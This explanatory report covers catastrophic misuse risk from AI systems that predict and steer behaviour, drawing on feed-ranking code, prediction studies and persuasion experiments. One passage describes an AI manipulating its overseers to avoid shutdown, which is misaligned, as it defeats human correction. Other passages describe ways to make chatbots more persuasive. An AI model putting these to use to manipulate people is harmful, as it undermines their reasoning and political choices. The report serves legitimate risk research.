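# Catastrophic misuse risk from AI systems that predict and influence human behaviour

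## What are behaviour-steering systems, and what would make their misuse catastrophic?

A behaviour-steering system is an AI system that predicts how people will respond and selects messages, content or sanctions to change what they do. Examples include the ranking software behind a social media feed, a chatbot that a campaign has instructed to win over voters, and a police database that scores residents and flags some for a visit. Governments, advertisers and propagandists tried to change people's behaviour long before computers existed. AI lets them predict each person's response individually and, with chatbots, write each person a separate message.

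Researchers disagree about how much harm the deliberate misuse of such systems could do. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) write that persuasive models could alter political campaigns, fraud and the sources people trust. They also write that the models could add almost nothing, because whole industries have already refined persuasion and messages for opposing sides may cancel out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, concluded that in experiments AI systems often match or outdo non-expert humans at changing people's views, but that evidence from real-world settings remains limited.

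### The feedback loop in one system

The For You feed on X (formerly Twitter) runs on a cycle of prediction, action and measurement. In the notes to its published code, X (2026) describes a program that starts from a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared. The program gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the wider network. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the pool at about 1,700 posts in the 2025 version of the code. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability of each of 15 reactions, including a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report to moderators. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals in the feed. Blocks and reports have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower.

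*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) separates two parts of this calculation, predicting how a user will react and deciding how much each reaction is worth. The platform chooses these values and can easily change them. In the version X published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like had a weight of 0.5. X had cut the weight of a reply to 5.0 in the version it published in August 2026.

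Such a cut can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B a 30% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. With the older weights, A scores 0.185 and B scores 0.177, so A ranks higher. If the reply weight is cut to 5.0 and the like weight stays the same, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.16, so B ranks higher. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so anyone who controls the weights can change what millions of people see without improving the model.

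The system adds each new like or block to the user's history and uses that history for later predictions, so the feed adapts to each person. X can also adapt the system. Bekavac and Mayer found that its settings can differ between experiment groups, which would let X show different rankings to different users, compare what they do and keep the version it prefers.

### Four families of system

Feeds and advertising systems choose among items that other people have made. They usually select for clicks, purchases or more time on the site, and much of what the public reads already reaches it through them.

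State scoring and surveillance systems follow the same cycle with different data and responses. An agency might collect payment records, travel records and camera images, estimate who is likely to break a rule or join a protest, and respond with a warning, a travel ban or an arrest. It then observes whether the person complies. Because people cannot ignore a sanction as they can an advertisement, these systems can change behaviour without persuading anyone.

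Conversational models, such as chatbots and AI companions, write the messages themselves. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) gave three reasons to treat them as a new kind of risk in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. A model can adjust its approach after each reply. Over a long acquaintance, it can influence the user in steps too small to notice. No human reviews the vast majority of these exchanges.

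The remaining family consists of models that simulate people, which need no contact with the public. Jones and Bergen describe how language models can stand in for sections of a population as digital focus groups, on which a campaign could test its messages before sending them. A simulator only predicts how people would respond, so another system has to deliver the messages.

These families of systems are beginning to merge. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, telling investors that the company was working on combining language models with the systems that recommend posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

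### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

El-Sayed and colleagues adapted the definitions in an older, standard classification of influence to generative AI. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) restated those definitions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* and built experiments on them. Persuasion is any influence that aims to change a belief or an action and that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion is persuasion that offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from nudging, which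 rearranges the options in front of a person, and from coercion, which takes options away by force or threat.

Suppose someone wants a voter to stay at home on election day. Giving her an honest argument that neither candidate would change the policy she cares about is rational persuasion. Playing on her fear of crowds until she stops weighing whether to vote is manipulation, and telling her that the polling station has moved is deception. An app that buries the election reminder several screens down is nudging her. An employer who threatens to dismiss her if she votes is coercing her.

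Researchers disagree about where manipulation begins. Some definitions require the influence to be covert, while the philosopher Michael Klenk has argued that manipulation can happen in the open. Persuasion and manipulation can also be mixed, as when a fitness coach cites good medical evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Jones and Bergen raise the selective use of facts, which can mislead even when each statement is true. Many definitions also require intention, and researchers disagree about whether a language model can have intentions. This matters less for misuse, because the person instructing the model supplies the intention.

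Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's control over her own reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm depends on what she goes on to believe or do. The European Union's AI Act mainly addresses outcome harm, since it prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Catastrophic harm is also outcome harm, so an assessment has to cover rational persuasion as well as manipulation, because rational persuasion can also end badly when people lack an important piece of information. Experiments tend to measure the effects of both together. Akbulut and colleagues tested a Google model on 10,101 participants and recorded changes in belief and behaviour that fair and unfair methods may both have produced.

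### How researchers measure an effect

Researchers measure the effect of a message by randomly assigning people to receive it or not, then comparing the two groups. The difference between the groups is called the treatment effect. Most results are expressed in one of three units.

Percentage points measure the gap between two percentages. If 40% of the comparison group and 43% of the treated group sign a petition, the effect is 3 percentage points, although the treated group's signing rate is 7.5% higher. Persuasion studies also use the unit for movement on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, which is easy to confuse with the first use. An average shift of 10 points on such a scale could mean that everyone became slightly less sure and nobody changed sides. The studies that Bengio and colleagues tabulate use percentage points for task errors, agreement with policies and belief in conspiracy theories,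 so a larger number in one row of the table does not necessarily mean a more powerful system.

Standard deviations express an effect relative to how widely people's answers vary without the message. Suppose answers on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, and a message moves the average from 50 to 55. The effect is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person scores higher than about 58% of the untreated group. This unit makes it possible to compare studies that used different scales, but it also makes the same 5-point shift look larger in a population whose answers vary less.

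An odds ratio means little unless the reader knows how common the behaviour was to begin with. It divides the odds of the behaviour in the treated group by the odds in the comparison group, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 20% of the comparison group and 25% of the treated group donate, the odds are 0.25 and 0.33, so the ratio is about 1.33 and the gain is 5 percentage points. For an action that only 2% of people would otherwise take, the same ratio raises the figure to about 2.6%, a gain of less than one point.

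### Why a small effect can do great harm

Total harm depends on the size of the effect, the number of people the system reaches and how long the effect lasts. If a chatbot talks to 2 million people and changes how 5% of them intend to vote, but four-fifths of those people change back before polling day, it has changed 20,000 votes. A feed that reaches 100 million people and shifts only 0.5% of them changes 500,000 votes if it runs until the polls close, so that the effect does not fade. Akbulut and colleagues point out more generally that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society.

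Duration covers how long exposure continues and how long its effects last afterwards. A study of nearly 5,000 X users, summarised by Nature Asia (2026), suggests that switching on the For You feed may make political opinions more conservative, and that the effects persist after people return to a chronological feed. If that holds more widely, ending the misuse of a feed would not immediately undo its effects.

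Reach is often the scarcest of the three. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people frequently costs more than producing it, and that exposure to competing views may limit the influence of any one source. The owner of a feed already has an audience, as does a state that can compel people to use its services, but an outsider with an excellent chatbot has to find one.

Multiplying the three quantities gives only a first estimate, because rival campaigns may cancel each other out and people who change their minds may influence their friends. Some decisions also have larger consequences than others. A million altered purchases may matter less than a few thousand altered votes in a close election, or the choices of a handful of military officers during a coup.

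### What counts as catastrophic

Harm is catastrophic if it kills a very large number of people, takes away a great deal of political freedom, or is hard to reverse. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use a similar notion of "severe harm", meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes the safety approach of the AI company Google DeepMind. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold, so borderline cases require judgement.

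Behaviour-steering systems could plausibly contribute to three kinds of catastrophe. The most direct is death on a very large scale, for example if a campaign of incitement set off mass killing. The second is an irreversible loss of political freedom. A government that could identify and break up every opposition group before it organised might become impossible to remove, even if it killed few people. The third is a failure to respond to another disaster. During a lethal epidemic, a population that had learned to distrust every warning might refuse measures that would have saved lives. The misuse would then account only for the deaths those measures would have prevented.

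The requirement that harm be irreversible excludes many serious harms. A rigged election is a grave wrong, but it is not catastrophic in this sense if voters can remove the winner at the next election. It would be catastrophic if the winner used the office to prevent any further free election. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could also cost billions without being catastrophic.

### Misuse, misaligned AI and structural change

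The same system can do harm in ways that call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Their main defences are therefore training the model to refuse harmful requests, allowing only vetted users access, monitoring requests and protecting the model from theft.

The definition is too narrow for behaviour-steering systems, because the developer or owner may be the one who intends the harm. Misuse therefore has to include harm by insiders, the people who own, run or command the system. A company that changed the weights of its own feed to keep an opposition party out of view would not need to steal anything or trick a model into compliance, and it could switch off the monitoring.

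An AI system is misaligned when it knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for instance by manipulating its overseers to avoid being shut down. Preventing misalignment does not prevent misuse, and may make misuse easier, because a system that reliably does what its operator wants is also more useful to a malicious operator. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that approaches without this drawback are possible in principle.

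Structural harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault. The feed on X shows how such harm can occur without anyone intending it. Its formula for scoring posts adds expected reactions together, so many expected likes can make up for few expected replies. Li and Gao found that, among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46% with posts linking to high-credibility sources. In their simulation of X's 2023 algorithm, the formula gave low-credibility posts more exposure than a rule requiring some expected replies or quotations would have.

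A single platform could correct that formula, so by Shah and colleagues' definition it becomes a structural problem only if something larger, such as competition for users' attention, prevents the correction. It would become misuse if an owner learned of the effect and kept the formula to spread falsehoods. The feed could behave identically in all of these cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need evidence about what its owners knew and wanted.

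## How well can AI predict what people will do?

A system that tries to steer behaviour can use three kinds of prediction, and it may be good at one but poor at the others. Suppose a campaign wants more people to vote. A group prediction would be that 60% of a town will vote. An individual prediction would be that one resident, Maria, has a 95% chance of voting. An effect prediction would be that a text message raises her neighbour Paul's chance of voting by 8 percentage points but doesn't change Maria's.

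To decide whom to text, a campaign needs to predict how a message would affect each person's vote. Even if it could forecast every resident's vote perfectly, it still wouldn't know whose vote the message would change. Predictions of the average effect on a whole group also help, because a campaign that knows which message works best on average can send it to everyone. Coercion is a partial exception, because police can detain someone based only on a prediction of what that person will do, as they have done in Xinjiang, even if the prediction is wrong.

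Predictions of how a message will affect a particular person are the hardest to check, because that person either receives the message or does not, and nobody can observe both outcomes. Randomised comparisons can measure effects only for groups, and they need large samples. Suppose 2,500 people answer a question on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, and half of them see a message first. The estimated average effect would typically be off by about 1 point due to chance, so a true effect of 4 points would be easy to detect. If the researchers split the sample into two equal groups and compare the message's effect in each, the typical error doubles to 2 points, and a true difference of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. They would need 40,000 people to measure that difference as clearly as the average effect.

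### Life outcomes

The Fragile Families Challenge, an early mass test of individual prediction, produced poor results (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). The organisers gave researchers data on 4,242 American families, each with a child born around the year 2000. The data included 12,942 variables per family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The 160 teams that submitted valid entries used the data to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit, the household's material hardship and eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or joined job training. Teams saw the true outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest.

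They scored each entry with a version of R², which compares its errors with those of a very simple guess:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, since the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89. A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and her marital status, all at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

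The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were also closer to one another than to the true outcomes. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended mostly on the family and very little on the technique. For evictions, layoffs and job training, the errors were largest for the families that experienced the event. An agency using these predictions to find families at risk would have missed many of the families it was looking for.

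A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and later work used much larger ones. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a model that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. According to *LifeSentence* (2026), life2vec was trained on the official records of six million Danes, which covered health, work, place of residence and wealth. It predicted deaths and aspects of personality more accurately than rival models with the same data. This is better evidence for individual prediction than the Fragile Families Challenge produced, but it concerns different outcomes. Official records clearly show age and illness, but they may not show why a family falls behind on its rent.

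*LifeSentence* describes a successor that learned from data on about 65,000 people and beat traditional models across 18 tasks. Researchers can give it the early part of a life and ask it to generate the rest, which its developers present as a way to explore what-if questions. But its answers don't predict the effect of changing something in a person's life. If people who retrain after losing a job usually find work sooner, the model would learn that pattern. Those people may have been more determined to begin with, though, so sending someone else on the same course might not help.

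### Choices in the laboratory

People's choices are easier to predict in psychology experiments, because participants choose among a few fixed options. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues presented a model of the same name that predicts such choices. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on data from experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025), the data covered more than 10 million trials by about 60,000 participants in 160 tasks. Centaur outperformed every model that researchers had built for a particular task.

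The published criticism is mostly about what this success means. Binz and colleagues first described Centaur as a unified model of human cognition, though Pirolli says they tempered that claim on publication. He thinks Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns about treating a match with people's choices as evidence that the model works like a human mind.

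Someone who wants to steer people may not care whether a model reasons as people do, since its forecasts are useful either way. But the difference matters when predicting the effects of an intervention, because a model that has learned which choices usually follow which situations could fail when the intervention creates a situation unlike those in its data. People also face far more options in ordinary life than in a laboratory task.

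### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about a real person and told to answer as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later, because people do not always respond the same way twice.

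In the first version of the study, the twins matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as well as participants matched their own answers when they retook it. Park and colleagues have since revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The revised results for 150 survey questions are as follows.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
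|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| Participants' own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The best twin now scores 92% on the measure behind the 85% figure, while always giving the most common answer would score 75%. The twin closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. This is a substantial result for individual prediction, and predictions based on demographic details alone close almost none of the gap.

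The gain did not extend to the economic games, in which players decide how much money to share with or entrust to others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins missed each person's choice by an average of 0.29. Guessing the sample average missed by 0.28, and the participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The twins tended to behave more like profit-maximisers than the people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

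In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) obtained much weaker results with new questions. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on the same people and their twins. The outcomes included attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 scored 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Twins built from only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, and a model given no information about the person averaged 0.734.

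The correlation between the people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. With demographic facts alone, the correlation was 0.145, so the 500 answers helped a little to predict who would score higher than whom.

The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Park and colleagues' original study correlated answers across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each question. A twin can do well on the first measure by reproducing answers that nearly everyone shares, such as rating family above politics, without distinguishing one person from another. In a more direct check that Park and colleagues have since run, their best twins agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, so they did pick up individual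 differences on that survey. We don't yet know whether they would do so on questions as unfamiliar as Peng and colleagues'.

Reactions to social media posts are closer to what a feed has to predict. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, published in *Scientific Reports* in September 2026, tested this kind of prediction. According to Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, 1,511 Serbian adults said how they would respond to 56 simulated posts, and 27 models tried to predict their answers from personal profiles. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, but always guessing the most common reactions would have been right 79.3% of the time. In a second test, the models predicted only whether each person would like or dislike a post. The best models reached a balanced accuracy of about 65.5%, where guessing scores 50%. More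 detailed profiles barely helped. The records of past reactions that X uses may be a better basis for prediction than what people say about themselves.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Language models look stronger when they predict averages. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a study by Monsa, Zohar and Arzy in which GPT-4 estimated the average answer to each question in two personality questionnaires before 600 people filled them in. The correlations between the estimates and the real averages were 0.71 and 0.85. A high correlation shows that the model ranks the questions well, but its estimates can still be too high or too low. In their studies, Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and calculated that a researcher could estimate the average about as well by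 asking ten people.

An operator choosing a message needs to forecast its average effect. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes an early attempt in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome of published field experiments about 78% of the time. It did worse on studies about gender and studies conducted outside the West. The published results may have been in GPT-4's training data, which could have inflated its accuracy.

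*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reduced that problem by using economics studies whose results came out after each model's training data ended. Vivalt gave the models the researchers' advance plans and asked for the size of each effect. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 1.3 points on the 100-point scale used above. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082. Astra's average squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 47% lower than that of always forecasting no effect.

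These forecasts of average effects are good, and they cover real interventions as well as surveys. Vivalt cautions that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to predict. A few papers whose results were predicted badly account for much of the error.

Simulating every participant and then comparing the simulated groups has worked less well. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with simulated twins, the best-informed twins overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. An operator who saw an effect of 0.5 standard deviations in such a simulation might get only 0.1 from the public. Larger simulated effects did tend to match larger real ones, with a correlation of 0.92, but five experiments are too few to show how generally this holds. Believable answers from simulated people are therefore weak evidence about effects, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that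 LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues.

These averages don't show who responds to what. The closest evidence comes from Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to rerun 154 psychology experiments. *The AI interviewer* reports that they recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is a case where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a message persuades young people but not older people. Some interactions are between two features of the experiment and don't involve the kind of person, so the 47% is only a rough guide. But it suggests that models are less accurate at predicting how different people will respond, which targeting depends on, than at predicting average effects.

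### What targeting can add

Targeting is worth doing only if it beats sending everyone the single best message. Write τ(m) for the effect of message m on a given person. The gain from perfect targeting is then

G = average over people of [the largest τ(m) for that person] − the largest of [the average τ(m) over people]

G is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best for them, minus the average effect when everyone gets the message that works best overall. G cannot be negative, because perfect targeting can still send everyone the same message. It is zero if one message is best for everybody, however strong that message is.

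Suppose, as an invented example, that a campaign has one message about jobs and one about crime, and that its audience consists of two equally large groups. The effects on support, in percentage points, are:

| | Younger voters | Older voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs message | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Crime message | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The jobs message is the best single choice, with an average effect of 4 points. If the campaign sends the jobs message to younger voters and the crime message to older voters, the average effect is (6 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5.5 points, so targeting adds 1.5 points.

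Now suppose the campaign has to guess each person's group and guesses correctly with probability q, whichever group the person is in. Younger voters then gain 6q + 1(1 − q) points on average, and older voters gain 5q + 2(1 − q). The overall average is 1.5 + 4q, so the gain over sending everyone the jobs message is 4q − 2.5. Perfect guesses give a gain of 1.5 points, but getting a fifth of them wrong cuts it by more than half, to 0.7. At 62.5% accuracy the gain is zero, and below that targeting does worse than the jobs message. A campaign that knew its error rate would then send everyone the jobs message, but an overconfident one would pay for targeting that persuades fewer people.

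A model that exaggerates every effect fivefold still picks the right message for each person, because the choice depends only on how the messages rank. Errors that change the ranking matter more, and they also make targeting look more effective than it is. For example, if two messages work equally well on everyone, small samples will still show one ahead in some groups and the other ahead in others. A campaign that chose the apparent winner in each group would expect a gain from targeting that did not exist.

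### Experiments with targeted messages

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) directly compared targeted messages with the single best message. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the study randomly assigned more than 5,000 participants to four groups. One group received no persuasive message, one received messages chosen to suit characteristics such as age, gender and party, one received messages chosen at random, and one received the message that had performed best in earlier tests. The difference in persuasion between the targeted group and the best-message group estimates the gain G, after any losses from prediction errors.

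Tappin and colleagues found that targeting did better than the alternatives on immigration, but its benefit varied widely between the two main policies they studied. The benefit was smaller still in a second experiment, which tested a less common campaign situation. MIT News quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying that targeting on one attribute worked as well as targeting on several.

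Two explanations for this follow from the formula. Extra attributes help only if they change which message is best for someone, and most may not. They also make estimates of an effect much noisier, because each group has fewer people. For example, three attributes with two values each split a test sample of 2,500 people into eight groups of about 310.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. Across four studies with 1,788 participants in total, messages that ChatGPT wrote to match a person's psychological profile were more influential than messages without personalisation. The studies show that a language model can automate tailoring that once needed a copywriter. They do not measure G, because a message without personalisation may not be the best message available. In the invented example,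 a campaign that compared perfect targeting with the crime message would report an advantage of 2.5 points, one point more than the real gain.

Tailored messages tend to have a smaller advantage when they are compared with strong generic ones. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared political messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals with generic messages it wrote. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. The result was similar regardless of which personal attributes were used, or how many. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) finds that, across the wider literature, tailored messages can beat generic ones, but large studies show little benefit over strong generic prompts. Personalisation also had only a small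 effect in experiments with chatbots that hold whole conversations.

The evidence on tailored text suggests that an operator would gain more from finding one very good message than from writing millions of personalised ones. It applies less directly to feeds, because a feed chooses among many topics and its users may differ more in what holds their attention than in which political argument convinces them.

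### Would more data or better models help?

Current AI systems are best at forecasting average effects across a group, and fairly good at predicting one person's answers to familiar survey questions. They are much worse at predicting answers to new questions, choices with money at stake and many life events. Targeting requires predicting effects on individuals, but there is little evidence on how well AI systems do this, and most of it suggests they do it poorly.

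More information about each person seems to bring diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, accuracy in predicting answers to the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. People's inconsistency also limits any model's accuracy, since a model can hardly be expected to predict answers that the person changes within two weeks.

Newer models predict more accurately, though recent progress has been slow. On the same 21 papers, Vivalt found an average squared error of 0.0299 for GPT-5.1, 0.0226 for Opus 4.6 and 0.0213 for GPT-6 Astra. Sampling noise in the studies accounted for about two-fifths of Astra's measured error among the forecasts where Vivalt could correct for it.

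Training on the right kind of data has improved predictions more. Park and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, above that of the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 without such training. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. Training on these responses improved simulations of other experiments. Randomised data like these are relevant to predicting the effects of an intervention in a way that a longer record of someone's past is not.

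Large platforms are best placed to collect such data. A study that needs 40,000 participants to detect a difference between groups is expensive for a university, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can run one easily. The value of the data depends on how much people differ in how they respond, because even perfect predictions would add little if the same message worked best for almost everyone. A platform can also manage with weaker predictions than a campaign that can send only one leaflet, because the platform can correct its mistakes through the feedback loop.

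## How far can AI systems change what people believe and do in experiments?

In a typical experiment on AI persuasion, paid volunteers rate how far they agree with a statement, chat with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. Researchers compare them with people who had a different conversation or none. Most of the effects below are average shifts on a 0-to-100 scale among people who agreed to take part and finished the experiment.

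### Political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed a total of 707 political issues with 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted participants' views by an average of 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

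Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, which developers do after a model has learned from its main body of text, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

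To make models more persuasive, the researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

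Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build a highly persuasive system and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. They would still need a large set of conversations with measured results. The small model also reached 9 points only with help from a second, large model, a version of GPT-4o.

Giving the models information about each participant made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers provided each person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than 1 point. A chatbot can therefore persuade well without making predictions about individuals, which is difficult for AI systems. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among people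 who disagreed at the start.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) extends the results on single policies in the UK to elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Akbulut and colleagues report that the models in those experiments persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

### AI against expert persuaders

An effect of 9 or 13 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, makes that comparison. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three measured opinions on ten UK policies, and the fourth measured donations to charity. The researchers did not tell participants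 whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote, and the researchers paid them to study these in advance. The best performers in every group except the random one could win up to £1,000. The table shows effects in points, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

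| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues sent 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

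The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, while the best individual human persuader moved it by an estimated 9.9 points. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Coaching did not clearly help. The returning debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead over the debaters in the same experiment fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 points after.

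The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to about the debaters' length and speed. An ordinary AI reply had 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With the AI restricted, the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

In the donation experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to give and obtained larger gifts from those who gave.

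The experiments favoured the AI in some ways. The human persuaders could not paste prepared text, type while waiting for a reply, or use their voice or face. All the persuaders were strangers, so the experiments did not compare an AI with a friend or a family doctor. But they show that an AI could replace skilled staff in a campaign run by text message, where a person can hold only a few conversations at once.

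### Why information seems to matter

The result with the slowed-down AI suggests that it persuades by including more information in a conversation. The 2025 experiments had already suggested this. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions about how to persuade. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques, including reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

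In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effects. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. The coaching result fits this explanation, because the debaters added only about 1.6 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would add about half a point, which is too little for the experiment to detect.

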